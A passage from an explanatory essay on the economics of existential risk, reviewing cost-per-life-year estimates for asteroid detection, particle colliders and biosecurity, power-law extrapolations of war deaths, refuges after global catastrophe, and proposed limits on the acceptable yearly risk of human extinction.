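The 1.6 million years is about how long *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, survived. It is modest compared with the billion years that Parfit and Bostrom used, and Matheny also left out space settlement. Even with these conservative assumptions, the system would meet the $100,000 standard if the chance of an impact were 40,000 times lower.

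### How much does the length of the future matter?

Discounting future lives or assuming a shorter future raises the cost. The table gives Matheny's results, along with figures for 1% and 3% that follow from the same inputs.

| Treatment of the future | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| No discounting, 1.6 million years | $2.50 |
| Weitzman's declining discount rate | $140.65 |
| No discounting, but humanity lasts only 1,000 years | $4,000 |
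| Constant rate of 1% | $40,000 |
| Constant rate of 3% | $120,000 |
| Constant rate of 5% | $200,000 |

The last row is easy to check. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an endless future counts as 20 years. Ten billion people living for 20 years gives 200 billion life-years, and reducing the risk by 1 in 2 million saves an expected 100,000 of them. Dividing the $20 billion cost by 100,000 gives $200,000 per life-year.

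Weitzman's recommended discount rate produces a far lower cost because it starts at 4% and falls to zero after 300 years. A life-year in the year 3000, or a million years after that, therefore counts for a little under 2% of a present one. Discounted this way, the 1.6 million years count as much as about 28,000 present ones.

With a constant discount rate, the system meets the $100,000 standard only if the rate is below 2.5%. This limit is somewhat too high, because it assumes that the asteroid would arrive at once. If the asteroid is equally likely to arrive in any year of the century, the loss is on average further away and counts for less. The cost at a 5% rate then rises from $200,000 to about $1 million per life-year, and the rate has to be below about 1.4% to meet the standard.

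### Which figures were guesses?

The chance of an impact has the best evidence, because scientists can estimate it from old craters and counts of asteroids. The cost of the system also looks reasonable. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 report that put the cost of tracking smaller asteroids and testing a deflection method at $250 million a year. That spending was expected to last less than a decade, but even a century at that rate would cost $25 billion.

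The 50% reduction was a guess, since nobody had deflected an asteroid by 2007. A NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of one in 2022, but that asteroid was only about 160 metres wide, and one 10 km wide has about 240,000 times the volume. Later writers have still used the same figure. AI Impacts uses it for asteroids, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) starts from a 50% cut in all global catastrophic risks that people cause or help to cause, an assumption with even less evidence behind it.

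Matheny also assumed that a 10 km asteroid would kill everyone. An asteroid of about that size wiped out the dinosaurs, but people can store food and build shelters, and Matheny proposed refuges for surviving a catastrophe. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that a 10 km impact would leave some safe places on Earth and that extinction would take an object about 100 km wide. The greatest threat of that size is a giant comet, and Salotti puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at 2.2 in a trillion.

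With that probability, Matheny's system would save only about 17,600 life-years on average, at more than $1 million each. But Salotti's strict standard for extinction requires enough energy to kill everything on the Earth's surface, and an object between 10 and 100 km wide might wipe out a species that depends on farming. If a 10 km impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the system would cost $250 per life-year.

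Astronomers have since ruled out most of the risk that Matheny wanted to reduce. By 2013, NASA believed it had found every near-Earth asteroid at least 10 km wide (Open Philanthropy, 2013). None of the large asteroids it had found threatened the Earth in the next few centuries. Matheny's figure of 1 in 1 million was a long-run average, which is the right figure to use before anyone has searched for the asteroids.

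### Newberry's estimate for asteroid detection

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's work by asking whether the search for near-Earth objects had been worth the roughly $600 million spent on it. Newberry used what people knew before the search began to estimate a cost of $18,000 per life saved, assuming large asteroids can cause extinction.

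Newberry calculated the cost per life, whereas Matheny calculated the cost per life-year. If a life lasts a century, Matheny's $2.50 per life-year is $250 per life, so Newberry's figure is 72 times as high. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| | Matheny | Newberry | Effect on cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 billion | $600 million | 33 times lower |
| Chance of an impact this century | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 1.5 times higher |
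| Chance that the impact causes extinction | 100% | 1% | 100 times higher |
| Chance of preventing the harm | 50% | 5% | 10 times higher |
| Future lives at stake | 160 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.6 times higher |

The 1% and 5% are no better supported than Matheny's 100% and 50%, and Newberry calls the 5% a placeholder. The assumed size of the future affects the estimate even more. If humanity could spread through the Solar System, Newberry's method implies that each dollar saved about 500 million lives.

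Newberry also made an estimate that does not involve extinction. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a century and might kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people. Assuming the same 5% chance of preventing the harm, the search cost about $31,600 per life saved. This is far below the roughly $9 million that American agencies were then willing to pay to save a life, but several times the $3,500 that the best charities needed.

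Finding the remaining asteroids is worth less. Newberry puts the remaining chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century at 1 in 150 million, and estimates that removing this risk would cost just under $1,800 per life if the work costs $1.2 billion. That figure assumes that such an impact would certainly cause extinction. If the chance of extinction is instead 1%, the cost rises to about $180,000 per life. Preventing the smaller catastrophe, at about $75,000 per life, is then the better reason to continue the search.

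More recent work has turned to asteroids that could destroy a city or region. In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a paper for *Management Science*, Palley, Jose and colleagues compared two telescopes using a decision tree with more than 200 branches. According to the Darden School of Business, where one of them teaches, they found that asteroids up to 140 metres wide now pose a greater combined threat than those over 500 metres, partly because astronomers have already found nearly all of the large ones. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile is worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million, and adding a space telescope is worthwhile above $3 million. Both figures are well below the $14.2 million per life that an American road safety agency uses.

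### Posner's calculation for a particle collider

Asteroids are an easy case because astronomers can count them, calculate their paths and, in principle, deflect them. In 2004 Posner had chosen a much harder case, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter on Earth into more of its kind.

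Posner carried out a cost-benefit analysis, which requires a value for human life in dollars. He began with $50,000 per person, multiplied it by six billion people, and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future generations. This made extinction a loss of $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article by Eric Johnson, sets out the rest of the calculation, which covers ten years:

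| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Scientific and technological benefits | $2.1 billion |
| Building and running the collider | −$1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction (1 in 1 million × $500 trillion) | −$0.5 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion |

Posner suggested on this basis that the experiment might not be worth running. He admitted that he had plucked the yearly benefit of $250 million "out of the air," and thought it far too high. Johnson replaced it with $350 million, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have forgotten to double the loss for future generations. Correcting this lowers the net benefit to about $950 million, which still supports his point that equally plausible guesses reverse the answer.

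The strangest figure in the calculation is its value of $50,000 per life. Studies of how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs suggested about $5 million. Posner defended the lower figure by arguing that people demand disproportionately little for accepting extremely small risks. Johnson objected that a death is just as bad whether it was likely or not. At $5 million per life, the expected loss is $30 billion even without counting future generations, and the collider looks like a very bad investment.

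Posner and Matheny both used a probability of 1 in 1 million but weighted the future very differently. Posner's doubling makes all future generations together worth as much as the present one. Matheny's 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years equal 160 trillion lives of 100 years each. Even at Posner's $50,000 per life, a 1 in 1 million chance of losing those lives is an expected loss of $8 trillion, thousands of times the collider's benefit.

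This makes the probability crucial, but Posner had no evidence comparable to the crater record of asteroid impacts to estimate it from. Researchers who study engineered diseases have the same problem.

### Can the method work for engineered diseases?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied Matheny's approach to biological weapons and dangerous research. They considered a programme to bring health systems everywhere up to international standards, which would cost about $250 billion for a century of protection. The World Bank had estimated that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the programme would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone who wanted to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical defences.

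They estimated the risk itself in three ways:

- **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave median estimates of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and 0.05% from a natural one.
- **Laboratory research.** Earlier work suggested a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that research on dangerous viruses would lead to a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary.
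- **Past attacks and wars.** Terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about three times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. If that pattern continues far beyond any attack on record, about 14 in a million would kill more than five billion people. They assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, and made a similar estimate for wars.

| Estimate of the risk | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | Cost per life-year, 5% discount rate |
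|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Without discounting, the programme looks very cost-effective on every probability estimate, even though the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. With a 5% discount rate, it meets the American health standard only if the survey is roughly right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that the survey is the least objective of the three sources. But the two lower estimates rely on past data and don't allow for technology that could give many more people access to such weapons.

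Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity. They compared it with preventing attacks that kill up to 100,000 people, for which the programme costs at least $250,000 per life-year. But they left out the large pandemics that the same programme would help to prevent. If the world can expect one pandemic per century as deadly as the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people, the programme would be worth buying even if no disease could cause extinction. Counting only those pandemics, it would cost $500 per life-year under their assumptions of a 20% reduction and 50 years saved per life.

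### Is prevention worthwhile for people now alive?

Matheny's asteroid system has some value even if we ignore future generations. A 1 in 2 million reduction in the chance that 10 billion people die saves 5,000 lives on average, at $4 million each. That is less than the $14.2 million American figure, and it barely changes if a few people would survive the impact. The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar rough estimate, which Boslough (2019) quotes. Rees assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people and that recovery would cost a decade of the world's economic output. He concluded that reducing the risk was worth $1 billion a year.

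In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the same kind of reasoning to argue that governments should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and disasters involving artificial intelligence. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on the value of all future lives, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

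A government that counts only its own citizens needs a larger reduction in risk than Matheny's system offers to justify the cost. The United States has about 340 million people, so the system would save 170 of them on average, at almost $120 million each. But if $20 billion could reduce some greater danger by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 34,000 Americans on average, at about $590,000 each. The case depends on whether the danger is large enough and whether the money would reduce it that much, which is much harder to establish for a war or an engineered disease than for an asteroid.

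Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations their full weight. This can be true only if cheap measures provide most of the possible reduction in risk. A world government that valued each present life at $14.2 million, and ignored future ones, would stop buying protection once saving another present life cost more than that. On Matheny's assumptions about the future, further protection would then still cost only about $9 per life-year.

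## Do disasters that kill most people go on to kill everyone?

Parfit assumed that the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people would recover. According to an article from IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, humanity would also have a good chance of recovering from any disaster that spares part of it. But if some collapses of civilization end in extinction, preventing large disasters also protects future generations.

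Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a disaster that kills most people, and a 0.5% chance of one that kills everyone at once. If one in ten disasters that kill most people later leads to extinction, they add one percentage point of extinction risk, twice as much as disasters that kill everyone at once. If only one in 1,000 does, they add 0.01 points, which is very little by comparison.

Survivors might also live on without ever rebuilding, which Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that any estimate of the chance of recovery after a collapse must be labeled as assuming the collapse has happened. In the example above, a large disaster has a 10% chance of happening, so a 5% chance of never recovering from one means only a 0.5% chance of both.

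### Why the largest disasters matter most

Hanson approached the problem through the sizes of past disasters. For many hazards, the chance of an event larger than *s* seems to follow a power law:

*P*(size > *s*) = *k* × *s*^(−*a*)

The constant *k* reflects how common the events are, and the exponent *a* reflects how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Events at least ten times as large are 10^*a* times as rare. The table gives Hanson's exponents, which he took from earlier studies, and what they imply.

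| Hazard | Exponent *a* | How much rarer events ten times as large are | Expected harm from events ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes and terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.4 | 25 times | 0.4 times as much |
| Floods (deaths) | 1.35 | 22 times | 0.4 times as much |
| Forest fires (area burned) | 0.66 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times as much |
| Hurricanes (deaths) | 0.58 | 3.8 times | 2.6 times as much |
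| Wars and earthquakes (deaths) | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times as much |
| Whooping cough and measles (deaths) | 0.26 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times as much |

The last column is 10 divided by the one before it. Wars that kill ten times as many people are only 2.6 times as rare, so they account for 3.9 times as many expected deaths. Whenever *a* is below 1, larger events account for more expected deaths than smaller ones. If the pattern holds up to 8 billion deaths and no war kills more than that, wars that kill more than 800 million people account for about three quarters of all expected war deaths.

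Hanson concluded that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars or epidemics should spend far more on preventing the largest ones. Preventing small wars can help prevent big ones, which often start small, but the two aims can also conflict. For example, letting countries have nuclear weapons may discourage small wars but encourage large ones.

Later estimates of the exponent for wars are higher but still below 1. The estimates here are on Hanson's scale, though many researchers use a version of the formula in which the exponent is larger by one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives 0.53 for wars between states, and *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives 0.54 to 0.64 for three conflict datasets. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives about 0.67 for 565 conflicts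 from the past 2,000 years.

The evidence on epidemics is weaker. Hanson's exponent comes from two diseases that nobody expects to end civilization. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed data on major historical epidemics and found that a power law might fit, but distributions with far fewer extreme events could explain the data equally well.

### Extrapolating from World War II

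World War II killed about 73 million people, so a war that killed all 8 billion people now alive would be about 110 times as deadly. With Hanson's exponent, it would be about seven times as rare (110^0.41 ≈ 7). In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars with more than 50 million deaths are about 345 years apart on average, so the table assumes one war on the scale of World War II every 350 years.

| Exponent | How much rarer a war that kills everyone is | Average wait | Chance in a century |
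|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 7 times | 2,400 years | 4.1% |
| 0.53 | 12 times | 4,200 years | 2.3% |
| 0.67 | 23 times | 8,200 years | 1.2% |

These figures are uncertain. The 350-year figure is based on a handful of wars, and even with a model, the wait for a very large war is hard to predict. According to Nautilus, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset put the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths at 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that it comes within 400 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 11,000.

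The estimate also depends on where the power law starts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started it at a single death and, using Hanson's exponent, estimated that 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than five billion people. Standard data on wars include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and starting the power law there gives about 1 in 560.

The most serious doubt is whether a power law is the right distribution. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, reviewed seven works that fitted a power law to battle deaths. One of them, a book by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, implies a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the risk by 2100 is about 1.2%. But only two of the seven works compared the power law with other distributions, and in both cases some of the others fitted as well as the power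 law did.

Vasco Grilo, in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, fitted 111 types of distribution to yearly war deaths. The power law gave a 0.012% chance of extinction per year. The median of all the estimates was about 6 in 100 trillion. In a comment on Grilo's post, Clare accepted that his own earlier estimate had been too high but thought the median far too low, since it implies one war that causes extinction in about 15 trillion years.

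Clare's argument is stronger than Grilo's. A median ignores how high the highest estimates are, which matters a great deal to anyone using expected value. Even if the power law has only a 1% chance of being correct, it adds a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, almost 20 million times Grilo's median. We can't determine from past wars whether 1% is the right weight.

Physical limits can also end a pattern long before it gets to disasters that would kill everyone. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, notes that rock breaks under too much pressure, which limits earthquakes to a magnitude not much above 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was far from a global catastrophe. Hanson's exponent for earthquakes is therefore no use for estimating the risk of extinction.

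Wars have no such obvious limit. Nineteenth-century armies could not have killed everyone, but Clare and Martin see no strong technological reason why a modern war could not. However, no conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the world's population, and one critic of Clare's estimate objected that people would be unlikely to keep fighting once 90% of them were dead. If a war does lead to human extinction, the last survivors will probably die from hunger, disease or the breakdown of society.

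### How a collapse adds to the death toll

Hanson defined social collapse as a fall in a society's productivity out of proportion to the disturbance that caused it. A rich society depends on many specialized systems, such as electricity, water, food, transport and medicine. If one fails for long enough, the others can fail too. A crisis also gives people less reason to cooperate. A judge who would normally refuse bribes may take one to stay alive. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop investing in anything a thief could take, and production falls further.

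As possible evidence, Hanson noted that earthquakes have an exponent of about 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths. If the strongest earthquakes were also the deadliest, ten times the energy would mean about 275 times as many deaths. Social collapse could explain part of this, as Hanson suggested, but so could location, since an earthquake under a city kills far more people than one under a desert.

Hanson also drew a speculative curve for the direct deaths from wars. On this curve, near the point of extinction, only one in 50 people who survive the disaster also survives the collapse. He had no data for this. The historical collapses he mentions, including those of Rome and the Maya, were regional, and none came close to ending the species.

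How many people remain at the end depends on how much they differ in their ability to survive. Distance from the disaster, stored wealth, health and military strength can all help. Hanson compared two extremes. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the death toll follows the power law until it reaches the whole population, and a disaster only slightly worse than one that kills most people kills them all. If people differ greatly, each further increase in severity kills a smaller share of humanity. He described this with the formula

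1 ÷ *deaths* = 1 ÷ *severity* + 1 ÷ *population*

Severity here is the death toll the power law would give if there were no limit on the number of people. With a population of 8 billion, a disaster with a severity of 8 billion kills half of them, and one with a severity of 72 billion kills 90%. A disaster that left only 100 people alive would need a severity of 80 million times the population.

For wars, Hanson put the yearly chance of extinction at roughly 1 in 1,000 if everyone is equally vulnerable. If vulnerability varies as in the formula, the yearly chance that fewer than 100 people survive is 1 in 500,000. The record of wars is consistent with both figures because it contains no war that killed most of humanity.

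The limited evidence suggests that people differ widely in their vulnerability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list Native American peoples that lost most of their members to European diseases, including the Western Abenaki, who lost 98%. Some people survived even in a population with no immunity to several new diseases. Beckstead adds that more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without relying on modern technology. A weapon designed to reach everyone could still overcome these natural differences.

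### The case for refuges

If a disaster might leave humanity just below the number it needs to survive, protecting a few more people could prevent extinction. Hanson used 100 people living close together as a reference point, because groups of about 70 seem to have colonized both Polynesia and the Americas. He thought their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Matheny, who also proposed refuges, called a delay of thousands of years a small setback compared with extinction.

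The figure of 100 is optimistic. We know about the founders of Polynesia because they succeeded, while groups that died out left no descendants to study. Hanson mentioned that some researchers put the minimum population for a species like ours at about 10,000. He also thought humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered around the world and could not reach one another.

Hanson calculated that halving the number of people needed for humanity to survive would reduce the rate of extinction-level wars by about 25%. Stored sperm, or some better way to preserve genes, might lower the number much further. Hanson wrote that cutting the number from 1,000 to ten would reduce the rate by a factor of 50, but his exponent gives a factor of only 100^0.41, or about 6.6.

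A refuge of the kind he had in mind would have to meet several conditions:

- **Strength.** It must withstand the disaster itself.
- **Protection from other survivors.** Desperate people might loot it, so it must be remote, well defended or secret.
- **Supplies.** The people inside need enough to last until they can live outside, and some way of knowing when that is.
- **Genetic diversity.** It must hold enough people or stored genes, or open in time to join survivors elsewhere.
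- **The right skills.** A hundred people cannot run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one. Hanson suggested housing real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, with the tools they use.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) think that refuges needing nothing from the Earth's surface are promising but hard to build. People in them could make food chemically and use groundwater or ice to carry away the heat that builds up underground.

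Beckstead is more doubtful about refuges. A refuge is useful only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when nobody outside could rebuild it without them. Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes other writers had proposed and found few that met these conditions.

| Catastrophe | Would a refuge help? |
|---|---|
| Hostile artificial intelligence, alien invasion, strangelets | No, because the people inside would die too |
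| Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, because plenty of people would survive anyway |
| Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Very little, because the damage lasts too long |
| Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Possibly, if everyone outside died |
| Loss of food production after an asteroid impact, volcanic eruption or nuclear war | Possibly, if the refuge kept its food from other survivors |
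| Social collapse after a war or pandemic | Possibly, by keeping an organized group together |

A cobalt bomb is a hypothetical nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive material. It could make the surface deadly for decades, but existing shelters rarely hold more than about a year of food. Beckstead also doubted that anyone could spread the material evenly enough to kill everyone outside the shelters. A pandemic would have to reach every isolated people to kill everyone.

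Many places already provide some of the protection that a refuge would. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, with several months of food, and the crew of an American nuclear submarine can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Few of these places could preserve humanity alone. American submarines, for example, carried no women until recently. Even so, a new refuge would add only the protection that these places lack.

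On Matheny's assumptions about the future, a $1 billion refuge that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion would cost about $60 per life-year. Refuges can therefore be good value even if Beckstead is right that they would rarely matter. A better objection is that the same money might do more elsewhere. Beckstead suggested conventional measures against pandemics and nuclear war, or ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis, but did not compare these with refuges in detail.

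### Could the survivors feed themselves and rebuild?

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive. Its author thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even then. If the climate changed only temporarily, survivors would need unusual ways of growing food for a decade at most. Radioactive fallout would raise the death toll but probably not kill everyone. But the estimate covers only the first few decades, and a population too small to sustain itself could shrink slowly for much longer.

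The hardest disaster to survive would be a sudden loss of sunlight after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact, which could make crops fail around the world. Our ancestors survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. People today have better technology, but a far smaller share of them know how to hunt or farm.

A later paper, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, concludes that adequate diets are technically achievable with cheap foods that current methods can produce without normal sunlight, but that people would starve if nobody had prepared. Preventing extinction requires much less than feeding everyone. Enough food for only 1% of today's population would support 80 million people. Beckstead worries that people might fight over the food, or share it so equally that nobody gets enough.

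Islands have an advantage because the sea keeps their climate milder and makes it easier to close their borders. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply during a nuclear winter catastrophe* estimates that New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops would provide only 29% of the energy its people need in a severe nuclear winter. But wheat and carrots grown on 38% of its present cropland would be enough for a basic diet, so the difficulty would be planting them in time.

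In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) drew on 152 documents about nuclear war, eruptions, asteroids, cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics, and concluded that no place on Earth is resilient to all of them. Australia did best. It grows plenty of food in several climate zones and lies far from most likely nuclear targets, but it depends on trade and is allied with the United States. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce more food than they need but could not sustain an industrial society without trade.

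Survivors on those small islands might preserve the species without restoring civilization. Hanson thought that even hunter-gatherers would eventually redevelop industry, and that on a cosmic scale it matters little whether this takes 1,000 years or 100,000. But Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that industrial technology grew out of particular European habits of science and invention and might never have appeared without them. If Mokyr is right, humanity could survive a collapse but never rebuild industry, and so lose most of its potential.

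Another disagreement is about resources. Hanson expected the metals and fuels we have already used up to make little difference, because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes simulations of the next 1,000 years in which resources matter a great deal. Societies collapse as many as eight times if they use up resources quickly and get little back after each collapse, but never collapse if depletion is slow and recovery is strong.

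These results depend on the assumed rates of depletion and recovery, so they are not a forecast. There has never been a global collapse, so no one has data on how often one ends in extinction. The one in ten that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used was an assumption. Even if humanity recovered from one collapse, a later one could still cause extinction. If each collapse had a 5% chance of ending in extinction, the total chance would be 14% over three collapses and 34% over eight.

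## How low should the yearly risk of human extinction be?

Matheny and Posner asked whether lowering a risk was worth what it cost. Another approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable and then stay below that limit. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear waste work this way. Even someone who rejects the total view can set a limit, because it can be based on a duty to protect later people rather than on the sum of their well-being.

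The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Given the world's population at the time, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who worked on the theory, believed that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far higher than the real risk.

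### Should the limit be zero?

Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, distinguished two attitudes to measures that might destroy humanity, such as nuclear power or genetic engineering. An extremely cautious society rejects anything that might lower its chance of survival, however large the finite benefit, while a very cautious one accepts a tiny risk if the benefit is large enough. Ng argued that extreme caution makes sense only if humanity's expected welfare is infinite.

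If welfare grows at a constant rate *i* and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction *r*, then

*expected welfare* = *present yearly welfare* ÷ (*r* − *i*)

This holds only if *r* is greater than *i*; otherwise the total is infinite. Ng guessed that the risk was about 0.01% a year, while the world's population was growing by more than 1% a year, so the total might seem to be infinite.

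Ng answered that such growth cannot last. After 20,000 years at 1% a year, the population would be more than 10⁸⁶ times as large, and there would not be enough matter within 20,000 light-years to make everyone's bodies. In twice the time, humanity could reach only about eight times as much matter, even travelling at the speed of light. Happiness per person has limits too, because a brain of a given size can enjoy only so much. Genetic engineering might raise that limit a trillionfold, but not infinitely.

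If humanity's future is finite, people can weigh a risk of extinction against a benefit. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, humanity can expect another 10,000 years. A measure with a one in a million chance of causing extinction shortens that future by less than four days on average. If welfare stays constant, the loss is less than four days of everyone's welfare. If humanity could instead expect a billion years, the same measure would shorten its future by 1,000 years on average. The risk worth taking therefore depends on the length of the future as well as on the benefit.

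Taleb (2014) proposes that when an action might cause irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, the people who want to take it must show that it is safe. This rule does not set how small the remaining risk must be.

### Kent's limit for particle colliders

Kent criticized two reports on the safety of the Brookhaven collider, which Posner also analysed. Both reports relied partly on cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. Since the Moon and the stars have survived, the chance that a collision creates a dangerous strangelet cannot be very high. The table shows the highest risk that this evidence allowed over the collider's planned ten years, and the average number of deaths if the risk were that high.

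| Source of the bound | Highest risk over ten years | Average deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven report, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN physicists' report, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven report, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven report, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The true risk may well be zero, and Kent acknowledged that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against killer strangelets convincing. He complained that both groups had at first presented the cosmic ray evidence as sufficient by itself. He thought the American government would never have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

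The CERN physicists also wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their evidence allowed, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." The Brookhaven physicists withdrew such claims after Kent objected, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

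Kent derived a stricter limit from British guidelines on nuclear waste, which did not accept more than a one in a million yearly risk of an accident that would kill about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so he divided the acceptable risk by a billion:

10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ a year

This counts only people now alive. Kent then assumed that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each would live for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

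The British guidelines applied to small groups living near a waste site, and limited the risk to each person. A disaster with a one in a million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would be within that limit, since each person's risk would be only one in a million. Kent's limit is so much lower because he considered the total number of deaths. That is the better choice for extinction, since under a limit on individual risk, 6,000 separate deaths a year count the same as a one in a million chance of losing everyone.

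Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test." It allows an artificial risk of extinction that is lower than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent put at roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that natural dangers do not excuse avoidable ones. Nearly everyone will die of natural causes, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

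A harder objection is that a limit on risk ignores benefits. Kent accepted that physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he pointed out that the reports had called the risk negligible, rather than claiming that the benefits justified it.

### Tonn's three obligations

Bruce Tonn, an American futurist, based his limit on what people owe to later generations. He used three criteria:

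- **Fairness** concerns how well the present generation treats later ones. The British guidelines that Kent cited follow a similar principle, that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people now.
- **Unfinished business** concerns what humanity has started but not completed. *Unfinished Business*, which lists Tonn among earlier writers who suggested this idea, notes how recent some of it is. People began to abolish legal hierarchies barely 200 years ago, and decoded the human genome only about 20 years ago.
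- **Maintaining options** means leaving later generations free to choose their own path. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, describe these as paths "through time and space."

Tonn concluded that the acceptable risk of extinction is at or below 10⁻²⁰ on all three criteria. If this is a yearly limit, it is 100,000 times stricter than Kent's first limit but 100 times looser than his second.

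To turn a duty to prevent extinction into a yearly limit on risk, someone has to decide how long humanity needs to survive and how certain it should be of lasting that long. Suppose humanity needs a billion years to achieve its aims, and a one in a million chance of going extinct before then is acceptable. The limit is then 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. A limit of 10⁻²⁰ a year would give humanity the same chance of lasting 100 trillion years, roughly until the last stars stop shining.

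Such a strict limit can require a great deal for very little benefit. On Kent's assumptions, there are 10¹⁹ life-years left to lose on Earth. If a society's yearly risk is 10⁻¹⁹, which is ten times Tonn's limit, meeting the limit for a year would save less than one life-year on average. At the American health standard of $100,000 per life-year, that is worth at most $90,000. Someone who also counts the settlement of space would value it far more highly.

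Tonn's paper appeared in the journal *Futures*, which devoted a special issue to human extinction later in 2009. *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) introduced articles on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. The issue suggested that it would be hard to kill the last people on Earth, but that several dangers might combine in unlikely ways to do it.

### Can anyone show that a risk is this small?

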